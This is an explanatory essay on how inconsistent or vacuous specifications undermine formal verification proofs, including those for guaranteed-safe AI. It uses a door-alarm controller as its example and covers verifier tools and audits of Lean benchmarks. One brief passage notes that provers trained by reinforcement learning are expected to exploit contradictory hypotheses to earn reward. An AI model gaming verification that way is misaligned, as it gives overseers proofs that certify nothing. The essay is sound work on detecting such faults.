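# Verification guarantees when the safety specification is inconsistent

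## What does a verifier prove, and where can a contradiction enter?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its specification requires. An engineer describes the system and its surroundings mathematically, writes down the conditions the system has to meet, and runs a program called a verifier, which looks for a proof that the conditions hold. The hardware industry adopted one automatic form of the method, model checking, in the 1980s. A proof covers every situation that the mathematical description includes, not just the ones somebody thought to test.

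Such a proof is only as good as its specification, and specifications can contradict themselves. Two conditions may require opposite actions at the same moment, or the specification may make assumptions about the system's surroundings that cannot all be true. The effect on the proof depends on where the contradiction is. The verifier may approve every system regardless of what it does, reject every system, or approve a sensible one because some event never happens.

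### Guaranteed-safe AI

The problem matters for AI because one line of safety research relies on proofs of this kind. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee comes from three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its environment; a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification relative to the world model. They argue against relying on tests alone because testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They note that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

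The idea has since gained some institutional support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs a £59 million programme on it, which has concentrated on verification tools and cybersecurity since May 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The plan is for fleets of AI agents to do much of the proving. Ammann concludes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current thesis, that trust will then depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. A contradiction in a specification is therefore a fault in one of the things that trust depends on.

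Appendix B of the 2024 paper gives the framework a formal definition, Definition B.1. Let $A$ be the set of actions, $S$ the set of world states and $O$ the set of observations. Write $\Delta(X)$ for the set of probability distributions over $X$, and $\mathcal{P}(X)$ for the set of all subsets of $X$. With $\Pi$ for the set of all policies and $M$ for the set of all world models, the ingredients are these:

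- A policy is a function $\pi : (O \times A)^* \times O \to \Delta(A)$. It takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action.
- A world model is a function $m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$. For each state and action it returns a *set* of probability distributions over what the system observes and which state the world is in. A set with one member is an ordinary probabilistic model. A larger set records that nobody knows which probabilities are the right ones.
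- A safety specification is a function $\psi : \Pi \times M \to [0,1]$, which gives every pair of policy and world model a score.
- A verifier is an algorithm $V_\psi : \Pi \times M \to \mathcal{P}([0,1])$ that computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$. It returns a set because it may manage only to place the score within a range, say between 0.999 and 1.

A guaranteed-safe system is then a tuple $\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi \rangle$ for which $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ lies in some permissible set. If that set is all values of at least 0.99, the range just mentioned passes.

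The verifier proves a fact about $\pi$ and $m$. That fact holds in the world only so far as $m$ is faithful, as critics of the approach have stressed. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, accepts this but replies that a model need not be exact so long as it errs on the side of including too many possibilities. Whatever holds across all the possibilities in a broad enough model also holds across the smaller number that the world contains. Dalrymple and colleagues work out a simple case of model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved over $n$ steps should hold in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$.

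However, the definition does not require that any policy be able to reach the permissible set. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude specifications with unbounded scores because they think complete satisfaction should be conceivable, since a system that can finish the job has no reason to keep optimising. But even when scores are capped at 1, there may be no policy that attains 1. If a specification is inconsistent, meaning that its parts cannot all be satisfied in every situation the world model allows, the best attainable score may be far lower.

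Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. This makes inconsistency a real risk, because different parties will propose rules to address different concerns. For example, a fire officer wants a door to open in an emergency, while a security manager wants it to shut, and each can write a reasonable rule without having seen the other's.

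### Requirements over time

To see exactly where two such rules collide, one needs a precise language for them. The usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. A formula of LTL describes a trace, which is an infinite sequence of steps $w(0), w(1), w(2), \ldots$ with a record at each step of which basic statements are true. On top of the ordinary "and" ($\wedge$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if … then" ($\to$), the logic has operators that refer to time. Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, gives the full rules, of which three matter here:

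- $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$, "next", is true of a trace if $\varphi$ is true of the part that starts at $w(1)$.
- $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$, "eventually", is true if $\varphi$ is true of the part that starts at some $w(i)$, the present step included.
- $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$, "always", is true if $\varphi$ is true of the part that starts at $w(i)$ for every $i$.

(Some papers use a circle, a diamond and a box instead of the letters.) The formula $p \to q$ ("if $p$, then $q$") is false only when $p$ is true and $q$ is false, so a conditional requirement holds automatically at any step where its "if" part, the trigger, is false.

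A formula is about a single trace, but a system can produce many, because its environment can behave in many ways. The basic statements therefore fall into inputs, which the environment controls, and outputs, which the system controls. A policy is a rule for choosing the outputs from what has happened so far, and it must have an answer to every sequence of inputs. It cannot refuse one. Given a formula $\varphi$, there are now three different things to establish:

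- A given system *satisfies* $\varphi$ if every one of its traces does. This is the definition in *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), and it is what a verifier checks.
- The formula is *satisfiable* if at least one trace satisfies it.
- The formula is *realizable* if there exists a system that satisfies it, so that some policy succeeds whatever the inputs turn out to be.

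Every realizable formula is satisfiable, since a system that always succeeds has at least one successful trace, but some satisfiable formulas are not realizable. *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems* (Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, 1989) studies this difference. It treats a specification as the rules of an infinite game between the system and the environment, which the system wins if the resulting trace is correct. A specification is realizable exactly when the system has a winning strategy. The game treats the environment as an opponent to cover everything it might do, but the real environment need not be hostile and may be only weather and passers-by.

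Checking realizability also takes much more computation than checking satisfiability. For the finite-state specifications that Abadi and colleagues study, checking satisfiability takes polynomial time, while their procedure for realizability takes exponential time. For LTL, the worst case for realizability is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to Finkbeiner. Abadi and colleagues argue against verifying abstract designs without regard for realizability, though the extra computation makes it tempting to check only satisfiability. At best, a programmer discovers during implementation that the design can't be built, and the team starts again. More dangerously, the programmer may build a slightly different system that can exist, and the proof then doesn't apply to the system in use.

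### A door with two alarms

Take a controller for a single door. The environment sets $f$ (the fire alarm is sounding) and $l$ (the intruder alarm is sounding). The controller sets $o$ (the door is unlocked). It has two requirements:

$$R_1 = \mathsf{G}(f \to \mathsf{X}\,o) \qquad\qquad R_2 = \mathsf{G}(l \to \mathsf{X}\,\neg o)$$

In words, whenever the fire alarm sounds, the door is unlocked at the next step, and whenever the intruder alarm sounds, the door is locked at the next step.

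The pair of rules is satisfiable. The simplest trace that shows this is one in which neither alarm ever sounds, so both triggers are always false and the door can do anything. This is vacuous satisfaction, where a requirement holds without being tested, and it is poor evidence that the rules work together. A better witness is a trace in which the fire alarm sounds only at step 0 and the intruder alarm only at step 5, with the door unlocked at step 1 and locked at step 6. Both triggers occur in this trace, and the controller responds correctly to each.

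If both alarms sound at step 0, $R_1$ requires the door to be unlocked at step 1 and $R_2$ requires it to be locked at the same step. Every policy therefore fails, even one with unlimited memory and computation that knows the whole future of both alarms. *TempoBench* (2025) has the environment set its inputs before the system responds, and other authors use the reverse order, but the conflict arises under either convention. Sounding both alarms is a counterstrategy, a plan by which the environment forces every policy to break some requirement. So the pair, though satisfiable, is unrealizable.

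Another way to put this is that $R_1$ and $R_2$ together logically imply

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg(f \wedge l),$$

that the two alarms never sound at once. Both rules look like rules about a door, but jointly they contain a claim about alarms, which the controller has no power to make true. This is the fault that Abadi and colleagues single out as subtler than plain logical inconsistency. For requirements of the form "this bad thing never happens", they observe, a specification is unrealizable exactly when it constrains the environment.

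One repair is to bring the hidden claim into the open as an assumption, a condition that the environment is presumed to meet. Call it $A_1 = \mathsf{G}\,\neg(f \wedge l)$. The verifier's task is now to prove $A_1 \to (R_1 \wedge R_2)$, and this formula is realizable. After a step with the fire alarm, unlock. After a step with the intruder alarm, lock. After a step with neither, leave the door as it is. As long as $A_1$ holds, these instructions never conflict, and each requirement is met at every step. (They are not necessarily *good* instructions. If the fire alarm sounds for one step and the intruder alarm for the next, the door opens and then locks again on anyone still inside, in full compliance with both rules.)

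Whether $A_1$ is true depends on how the alarms are wired and on what burglars do, since a burglar may well pull a fire handle on the way in. A careful modeller who is unsure will keep the double alarm in the world model, because it is safer for the model to include too many possibilities than too few. Here, keeping it makes a realizable specification unrealizable. A more conservative world model includes more situations in which two triggers can coincide.

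The conflict remains when a verifier reports probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and it can lower the best score any policy can reach. Let the score $\psi(\pi, m)$ be the probability that both requirements hold throughout a run, taking the worst case wherever the model leaves probabilities unspecified. Suppose that at each step both alarms sound with probability $p$, independently of every other step. Then no policy can score more than $(1-p)^n$ over $n$ steps, and the policy above attains this ceiling. With one-minute steps and $p$ at one in a million (invented figures), the ceiling for a year is about 0.59. If the model rules out the double alarm, the ceiling is 1, and if the model puts no upper bound on $p$, the ceiling is 0. The best score under the same two rules therefore depends on what the world model assumes about the double alarm. A verifier that reported 0.59 would be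 right, but a reader could easily blame the controller for the 0.41 shortfall, which comes from the conflicting rules.

The door's clash is easy to spot because it falls within a single step, but other clashes can't be pinned to one step. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, give the example of an arbiter that shares one resource between two processes. Each request must eventually get a grant, $\mathsf{G}(r_i \to \mathsf{F}\,g_i)$ for $i = 1, 2$, and the arbiter may issue no grants while an external signal $a$ is off, $\mathsf{G}(\neg a \to \neg g_1 \wedge \neg g_2)$. If a process makes a request and $a$ then stays off forever, the arbiter must break one of the rules, yet there is no step at which it becomes too late to grant the request. Adding the assumption that $a$ is on infinitely often, $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,a$,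 makes the specification realizable. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) reports several unrealizable specifications from real attempts to specify hardware, and illustrates the problem with a request that must eventually get a grant and a cancel signal that forbids a grant at the next step.

### Three places for the contradiction

Kress-Gazit and Torfah divide a specification into assumptions about the environment and conditions on the system. They call the conditions "guarantees", as most writers on synthesis do, but "requirements" avoids confusion with any guarantee the verifier itself gives. Either group can contain a contradiction, and the consequences in the two cases are nearly opposite.

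Suppose the contradiction is in the assumptions. A colleague of the engineer who wrote $A_1$ runs the maintenance schedule and adds $A_2 = \mathsf{F}(f \wedge l)$, because a test will at some point sound both alarms together. Each assumption is reasonable by itself, but no trace satisfies both. The verifier has to show that every trace that meets the assumptions also meets the requirements. Since no trace meets the assumptions, this is true, and it would be true for any other requirements in place of $R_1$ and $R_2$. Even a controller that locks the door on a fire alarm passes. Definition B.1 allows the same problem, because a world model may return any set of distributions, and the definition does not exclude the empty set. If a modeller builds in constraints that contradict each other, the set is empty, and any claim about all of its members is true.

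Second, the requirements can contradict each other outright. Suppose a fire code requires the door to be unlocked at all times, $\mathsf{G}\,o$, and an insurer requires it to be locked infinitely often, $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\neg o$. Neither formula has a trigger, so they conflict whatever the environment does. Together they are unsatisfiable, and therefore unrealizable, so every policy fails in every world model that allows at least one execution. This is less dangerous than contradictory assumptions, since no unsafe system passes verification, but it can waste a great deal of effort. A failed proof looks much the same whether the policy is bad or the task is impossible, so a team that does not suspect the specification may keep adjusting the policy.

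The door with its original two rules belongs to neither group. Many traces satisfy both $R_1$ and $R_2$, and the rules conflict only when their triggers coincide. If the world model includes the double alarm, the verifier rejects every policy, as it would for an outright contradiction. If the model omits the double alarm, the verifier approves the sensible policy, and the proof is sound. Whether the proof applies outside the model depends on why the double alarm is missing. The proof is the same whether an interlock in the wiring makes the double alarm impossible or the modeller didn't think of it.

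| Where the contradiction lies | Door example | Which policies pass | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between assumptions | The alarms never sound together; at some point they do | All of them, including one that locks the door on a fire alarm | It does not, unless someone checks the assumptions or tries to prove something absurd |
| Between requirements | The door is always unlocked; it is locked again and again | None | Every proof attempt fails, which is easy to mistake for a faulty policy |
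| Between conditional requirements whose triggers coincide | Unlock on a fire alarm; lock on an intruder alarm | None if the world model includes both alarms at once; a sensible one if it does not | Only when the world model, or the building, produces both alarms together |

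## What does a proof from contradictory assumptions establish?

Every system passes verification under contradictory assumptions because, in classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. This rule is called the principle of explosion.

### From a contradiction to any claim

Suppose a specification assumes both $P$ and $\neg P$, and let $Q$ be any statement at all.

1. $P$ is true, by assumption.
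2. So "$P$ or $Q$" is true, since an "or" needs only one true side.
3. $P$ is false, by the other assumption.
4. "$P$ or $Q$" is true and $P$ is false, so $Q$ is true.

Suppose the door example keeps the assumption $A_1 = \mathsf{G}\,\neg(f \wedge l)$, that the two alarms never sound together, and an engineer who wants to study the double alarm adds $A_3 = f \wedge l$. $A_3$ has no temporal operator, so it applies only to step 0. Let $P$ be "both alarms sound at step 0" and let $Q$ be "this controller unlocks the door after every fire alarm". The four steps prove $Q$ without using any fact about the controller, so the proof would hold even if the controller acted at random at each step. The same steps also prove that the controller does *not* unlock the door after every fire alarm.

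The proof is valid all the same, but it covers only executions that satisfy the assumptions, and there are none. Any real building violates at least one of the assumptions, so the proof never applies to it. (Paraconsistent logics block the inference, often by rejecting step 4, but the verifiers discussed below use logics in which it goes through.)

A proof that starts from a contradictory list of assumptions can still be good, though. The sensible controller, which unlocks after a fire alarm and locks after an intruder alarm, has a proof from $A_1$ alone, which still holds if someone deletes $A_3$. But the verdict "proved" doesn't show which assumptions the proof used, and an automatic prover returns the first proof it finds.

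### An empty world model

Contradictory constraints can also leave a world model $m$ with an empty set of distributions, which Definition B.1 of Dalrymple and colleagues permits. To see what an empty set does to the score $\psi(\pi, m)$, take the score, as before, to be the worst-case probability that the policy keeps all its requirements. For simplicity, let the policy always choose the same action $a_s$ in state $s$, and let $V_k(s)$ be its worst-case score over the next $k$ steps. Then

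$$V_0(s) = 1, \qquad V_{k+1}(s) = \inf_{\mu \in m(s,a_s)} \mathbb{E}_{(o,s') \sim \mu}\big[\,c(s,a_s,s')\,V_k(s')\,\big].$$

Here $c$ is 0 if the step breaks a requirement and 1 otherwise, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what may happen next, and $\inf$ (the greatest lower bound) takes the worst case over the distributions in the set. If $m(s,a_s)$ is empty, every number from 0 to 1 is a lower bound, because there is no distribution that could give a lower value. The greatest of these numbers is 1, so the policy gets a perfect score from $s$ onwards.

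A single empty set can make an otherwise sensible model give misleading results. Suppose the controller can also reset the alarm panel. The data sheet gives the panel at least a 95% chance of restarting by the next step, the maintenance log implies at most 90% (invented figures), and the modeller imposes both constraints. No distribution satisfies both, so the set for "reset" is empty. In the model where both alarms sometimes sound at once, no policy could score above about 0.59 over a year. With the reset added, a controller that resets the panel at the first step scores 1, so a program that searches for the best policy will pick it. It gets that score because the model doesn't specify what happens after a reset, not because resetting is safe.

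Replacing $\mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$ in the definition with $\mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)) \setminus \{\varnothing\}$ fixes this by requiring non-empty sets. If there are finitely many outcomes and the constraints are linear, as they are for the panel, a linear program either finds a distribution that satisfies them or shows that none exists. This change fixes only the world model. Assumptions in the specification can still contradict each other or rule out every execution that the model allows.

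The verifier's answer is also a set and needs the same condition. The system passes if that set lies within the permissible range, and the empty set lies within every range. If a verifier combined a lower bound of 0.9 with an upper bound of 0.8, one of which is wrong, its answer would be the empty set and the system would pass. Requiring the answer to contain the true score prevents this.

### How program verifiers look for contradictions

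Verifiers for ordinary software have the same problem, and their developers have built checks for it. These tools usually verify one function at a time against a contract, which has a precondition that callers must meet and a postcondition that the function must satisfy. *No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a C function that returns its input unchanged. Its contract requires the input to be both less than zero and greater than zero, and states that the result is 42. Frama-C, a popular verifier for C, proves the contract in full.

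The verifier normally catches a contradictory precondition when it checks a call to the function, because it requires a proof that the precondition holds and no such proof exists. But a function at the top of the program has no caller, so its precondition is never checked. Assumptions about the environment also go unchecked. Alarms and burglars are not program code, so no other proof has to establish $A_1$.

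Functions whose code is elsewhere can also introduce contradictions, because the verifier assumes their postconditions without checking them. In a second example from Blanchard and colleagues, an external function has postconditions that require it to change nothing in memory and also to add one to a variable. The verifier can then prove any claim about what happens after the call.

The most direct check for contradictory assumptions is to have the verifier try to prove "false" from them. Verifiers do most of their proving with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The verifier sends the solver the assumptions together with the negation of the goal. If no values satisfy all of these at once, the goal follows from the assumptions. No values satisfy contradictory assumptions, so any goal comes back as proved, including "false".

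Developers call such a check a smoke test. According to the manual for Frama-C's proof plug-in, the tool can run smoke tests on preconditions, on the assumptions for particular cases and on loop invariants (conditions that must hold on every pass through a loop). It can also try to prove "false" at points inside the program. If it succeeds, no execution that respects the specification reaches that point, so anything proved there holds trivially. The code may be unreachable by design, such as a safeguard against an impossible input, so Frama-C lets the programmer mark it as intentional. Smoke tests are off by default, and each has a two-second time limit.

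Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, instead examines proofs that have already succeeded. The developers' description, Dafny (2023), gives the example of a search function specified to return a position strictly between two others. If a caller passes it positions 0 and 1, there is no whole number between them, so the specification is contradictory for this call and Dafny proves a false statement about the result. An optional setting, new in version 4.4, produces a warning whenever a proof never used its goal. Dafny finds these proofs by getting an unsatisfiable core from the solver. This core is a subset of the formulas that is contradictory by itself. If the negated goal isn't in the core, the other formulas contradict each other without it.

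*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) compares this method with smoke tests in Boogie, the intermediate language into which Dafny translates programs. Smoke tests insert the claim "false" at various places and report each one that the solver can prove. The smoke tests failed on many of the benchmarks, so the comparison covers only one of four code bases, a private project with 11,042 proof goals. Smoke testing took about 11,000 seconds and gave 2,897 warnings, too many for developers to go through. Dafny's method took about 8,400 seconds and gave 78 warnings, most of them about superfluous assumptions or assertions rather than contradictions.

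### What a passed check leaves open

Both methods can miss contradictions. An unsatisfiable core need not be minimal, so it may include the goal even when the assumptions alone are contradictory, in which case Dafny gives no warning. A smoke test detects a contradiction only if the solver finds it, and the solver may instead return "unknown", often because it ran out of time. Frama-C displays "Passed" if no prover derives "false", even when every prover stopped without an answer, although its manual states that such a test is not conclusive.

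Blanchard and colleagues report on a JavaCard virtual machine (the software that runs small programs on smart cards) with over 7,000 lines of C and more than 30,000 lines of specification. Frama-C generated 2,350 smoke tests, and 37 raised an alarm. All 37 were spurious because they concerned code that the team's assumptions deliberately excluded. With one second per test instead of two, the tool missed five of the 37. Raising the limit to ten seconds produced no more alarms, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that none remain. For assumptions in ordinary first-order logic, an exhaustive search for a proof of "false" will eventually find one if it exists, but there is no general way to compute how long to wait.

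A concrete example that satisfies all the assumptions proves that they are consistent. Whatever follows from the assumptions must be true of the example, and "false" is true of nothing, so "false" doesn't follow from them. A trace in which neither alarm ever sounds satisfies $A_1$, and a trace in which both sound at step 0 satisfies $A_3$. No trace satisfies both, so checking the assumptions one by one would miss the contradiction. For assumptions in linear temporal logic, a program can always determine whether some trace satisfies them all. With richer assumptions about numbers or data structures, someone may have to construct an example by hand. An example shows that the assumptions could be true together, but they may still be false of the building.

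Some proof systems already produce witnesses for another purpose. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents develop proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every proof mechanically. When an agent claims that a target is false, the system tries, among other things, to build a countermodel, an example that meets every hypothesis but violates the target. The result must pass Lean's check. A countermodel also shows that the hypotheses are consistent, but a provable theorem has no countermodel, so someone has to look for a witness separately.

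Gödel's second incompleteness theorem sets a limit here. Let $T$ be a consistent theory whose axioms a computer program can list and which includes a modest amount of arithmetic. Then $T$ cannot prove $\mathrm{Con}(T)$, the standard arithmetical sentence expressing that no proof in $T$ ends in a contradiction. A *stronger* theory may still prove $\mathrm{Con}(T)$, as standard set theory does for Peano arithmetic. The theorem also doesn't rule out exhibiting a trace that satisfies $A_1$.

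A witness inside $T$ establishes relative consistency. Suppose $T$ proves that something satisfies the hypotheses $H$. If adding the assumption $H(c)$, for a new name $c$, led to a contradiction, then $T$ could also prove that nothing satisfies $H$, so $T$ would already be inconsistent. The hypotheses therefore introduce no contradiction of their own, but the verifier can't certify its entire background logic from within.

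That background is a source of errors. In one of Tomb and Joshi's four code bases, 69 of 301 warnings came from a contradiction in the axioms that Dafny generates to describe computer memory. The developers have since fixed the contradiction. Blanchard and colleagues likewise used smoke tests to find soundness bugs in Frama-C's library of axioms, then turned most of the axioms into statements that need a proof.

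### Contradictions in machine-written specifications

Language models now write specifications and theorem statements as well as proofs, so a contradiction can enter without any person having written it. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found a contradiction while translating the US standards institute's Digital Library of Mathematical Functions into Lean. For an entry on the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, one language model translated the Lean statement back into English, and a second model judged the result faithful to the source. When the researchers reviewed the proof, they saw that two of the hypotheses, one about the completeness of the list of zeros and one about its order, contradicted each other.

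They responded with an automatic check that works much like Dafny's. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with an opaque symbol, which has no known properties, and tries to compile the same proof. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. The check can miss a contradiction if the proof breaks down the conclusion before using the contradiction. For instance, a proof might split the conclusion into two parts and derive each from the same contradiction. The opaque symbol can't be split, so the proof fails to compile and the check doesn't flag the contradiction.

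Mei and Douglas combined this check with numerical tests and two forms of review by language models, and ran the combination on three datasets with known errors. On 471 statements from their own library, some with errors they had introduced deliberately, the combination accepted 105, of which 5 were wrong (4.8%). GPT-5.5 as the sole judge accepted 178, of which 28 were wrong (15.7%). On the other two datasets, the error rate among accepted statements fell from 4.4% to 1.9% and from 14.8% to 9.2%. The combination also raised more false alarms, flagging 45% of the correct statements in their own library, against 18% for GPT-5.5. These figures are for all the checks together, so they don't show how often hypotheses were contradictory.

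A larger audit has a similar limitation. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers over about 10,000 Lean problems from five collections in 13 released versions. The checkers produced 398 findings with a machine-checkable certificate that a statement was unprovable or vacuous. Many versions repeat the same problems and the total includes other defects, so these findings don't imply that 4% of the problems have contradictory hypotheses. The audit flagged 199 unsound axioms and 79 statements with counterexamples, so contradictory hypotheses are probably a minority of the findings.

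Hypotheses can easily become contradictory by accident. In one example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, a problem about repeating sequences needed $N$ to be the smallest period, so the Lean version assumed that no smaller number was a period. But the smaller numbers included 0, and every sequence repeats after 0 steps. The hypotheses were therefore unsatisfiable, and a prover could solve the problem in a line or two. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any loophole that earns a reward. A contradictory hypothesis would be an especially useful loophole because any conclusion follows from it.

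Unlike contradictory assumptions, contradictory requirements tend to be discovered during proof attempts, because the attempts fail. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that build verified software, reports that inconsistent sets of specifications can get past automatic checks and human curators and show up only when an agent tries to prove them. The benchmark therefore also accepts a machine-checked proof of the conflict as a result.

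For program specifications, a study of code with known bugs gives an upper bound. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three language models 903 faulty C programs, each with a description in English of what the program should do. The models, which did not know that the code was wrong, had to write specifications for Frama-C to check. A faithful specification should fail on a faulty program, but some passed:

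| Model | Well-formed specifications | Passed on faulty code | Of these, "misled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 83 (16.9%) | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 (4.5%) | 27 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 513 | 69 (13.5%) | 36 |

Wang and colleagues sorted the passing specifications by running the programs on test cases and recording which runs violated the specification. They labelled a specification "weak" if it let most of the wrong answers through and rejected hardly any right ones, and "misled" otherwise. They didn't count contradictory preconditions separately, but specifications containing them would be labelled misled, because every run violates a contradictory precondition and so right and wrong answers alike would be rejected. Specifications with contradictory preconditions can therefore make up at most 10%, 4% and 7% of the three models' well-formed specifications. The true shares are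 probably much lower, since Wang and colleagues attribute the misled cases mainly to models that copied the program's faulty behaviour into the specification.

Even a low rate of contradictions is a problem for a tool that relies on machine-written contracts without human review. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) presents such a tool, which uses contracts inferred by a language model to check whether two versions of a program behave alike. The paper's main theorem holds vacuously if the inferred precondition is unsatisfiable, so the tool automatically probes for this.

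## How can a requirement hold without being tested, and how do model checkers detect it?

A requirement can hold vacuously because its trigger never occurs, even when all the assumptions are consistent and true. Suppose the modeller forgot to connect the intruder sensor, so $l$ is false at every step of every trace in the world model. Then the door's second requirement, $R_2 = \mathsf{G}(l \to \mathsf{X}\,\neg o)$, holds for every controller, including one that never locks the door. The verifier reports success for that controller, as it would for one that responds to intruders correctly.

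Only the proof of $R_2$ is vacuous, so the problem is narrower than with contradictory assumptions. The model still has traces, and the fire alarm sounds in some of them, so a proof of $R_1$ still shows that the controller responds to the alarm.

### From failed triggers to a general definition

Beatty and Bryant described this problem in 1994 and called it antecedent failure, after the logician's name for the "if" part of a conditional. Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, engineers at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, then found that it was common. They reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (quoted in Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010, *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*). The figure comes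 from one company's first runs, when errors are most plentiful, so the rate for a mature specification is probably lower.

Beer and colleagues also generalised the idea beyond triggers. Suppose a formula $\varphi$ holds in a model and contains a subformula $\psi$, a part that is itself a formula. If $\varphi$ would still hold with any other formula in place of $\psi$, then $\psi$ does not affect the result and $\varphi$ holds vacuously. In the building without a working intruder sensor, the response in $R_2$, $\neg o$, does not affect the result. The requirement would still hold if $\neg o$ were replaced with "the fire alarm is sounding".

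The definition also covers requirements whose triggers do occur. If a controller keeps the door locked permanently, $R_2$ holds however often the intruder alarm sounds, so the trigger is the part that doesn't affect the result.

### Why one replacement is enough

The definition refers to every possible replacement, and there are infinitely many. Kupferman and Vardi reduced them to one. *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, by Ben-David and Kupferman, uses the same method. The method relies on the polarity of a subformula, which is positive if the subformula lies under an even number of negations and negative if odd. Since $p \to q$ is shorthand for $\neg p \vee q$, the trigger $p$ lies under one more negation than the implication itself.

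Making a positive part true more often can only help the whole formula to hold. The hardest replacement for a positive part is therefore "false", which is never true, and the hardest for a negative part is "true". A formula that still holds after the hardest replacement would hold after any other. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model checker on $\varphi$, and continue only if it holds.
2. Choose one occurrence of a subformula and count the negations above it.
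3. Replace that occurrence by "false" if the count is even, or by "true" if it is odd.
4. Run the model checker on the new formula. If it holds, $\varphi$ passed vacuously. If it fails, the chosen part matters.

In $R_2$, the response $\neg o$ is positive, so the new formula is $\mathsf{G}(l \to \mathsf{X}\,\mathit{false})$. Every trace is infinite, so each step has a next step and $\mathsf{X}\,\mathit{false}$ is false at every step. The formula therefore reduces to $\mathsf{G}\,\neg l$, which means the intruder alarm never sounds. This holds in the building without a working sensor, so $R_2$ passed vacuously.

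The same method gives two checks for each of the door's requirements:

| Requirement | Replacement | New formula | What it means if the new formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | Response by "false" | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg f$ | The fire alarm never sounds |
| $R_1$ | Trigger by "true" | $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{X}\,o$ | The door is unlocked from step 1 onwards |
| $R_2$ | Response by "false" | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg l$ | The intruder alarm never sounds |
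| $R_2$ | Trigger by "true" | $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{X}\,\neg o$ | The door is locked from step 1 onwards |

Now suppose the modeller connects the sensor. $\mathsf{G}\,\neg l$ fails, and the model checker returns a counterexample, a trace in which the intruder alarm sounds at, say, step 5. The controller satisfies $R_2$ on every trace, so in this one the door is locked at step 6. The counterexample to $\mathsf{G}\,\neg l$ therefore shows a case in which the alarm triggers $R_2$ and the controller satisfies it. Beer and colleagues called such a trace an interesting witness.

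An interesting witness is worth reading even though the requirement has passed. For example, if the fire alarm sounds at step 4, the trace shows the door locking again while people are still inside, which both rules permit.

### What a thorough check costs and finds

A tool can find every vacuous requirement by replacing only the basic statements in a formula, such as $l$ or $o$, rather than every subformula. Changing something inside a subformula is one way of changing that subformula, so if the subformula doesn't matter, nothing inside it matters either. A formula of length $n$ can still have about $n$ basic statements, and so about $n$ altered versions. Checking each version separately takes work proportional to $n^2$.

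Beer and colleagues limited the computation by restricting the form of the requirements and replacing only one part of each, which they designated as interesting. Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* shows what this shortcut can miss. It uses computation tree logic (CTL), which, unlike LTL, distinguishes what happens on all of a system's possible paths, written $\mathsf{A}$, from what happens on at least one, written $\mathsf{E}$.

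One of Purandare and Somenzi's cases is a floating-point multiplier that takes three clock cycles to finish. Most of its requirements have the form "if $p$ holds now, $q$ holds three cycles later". The single replacement turns this into "$p$ never holds", which fails because $p$ holds in the first cycle, so the shortcut reports no problem. Purandare and Somenzi instead replaced each basic statement. For a requirement that valid inputs at the start give a valid output, 20 of the 24 replacements passed.

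They examined these passes and found two faults. The model of the environment never set one of the multiplier's inputs, and an overflow could corrupt the leading bit of the exponent. They also found that the output was valid whatever the inputs were, so they could strengthen the requirement by dropping its trigger. The trigger did occur in this model, so a search for antecedent failure alone would have found none of these results.

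To reduce computation, their algorithm checks the original formula and all its altered versions in a single pass, working from the smallest parts up. For each part, it computes the set of states where that part holds, before and after the replacement. Polarity determines which of the two sets contains the other, so the algorithm can use one as a starting point for computing the other. The worst case is still quadratic, but in practice the extra computation was small. Occasionally the combined check was faster than model checking the original formula alone.

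Some of the warnings were useless. In the dining philosophers problem, a standard exercise about sharing resources, neighbours at a round table must never hold the same chopstick at once. The check produced several warnings about this requirement, but they showed only that the same condition could be written more briefly. Purandare and Somenzi consider such warnings reasonable to accept, given the faults they found elsewhere.

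### When the same part appears more than once

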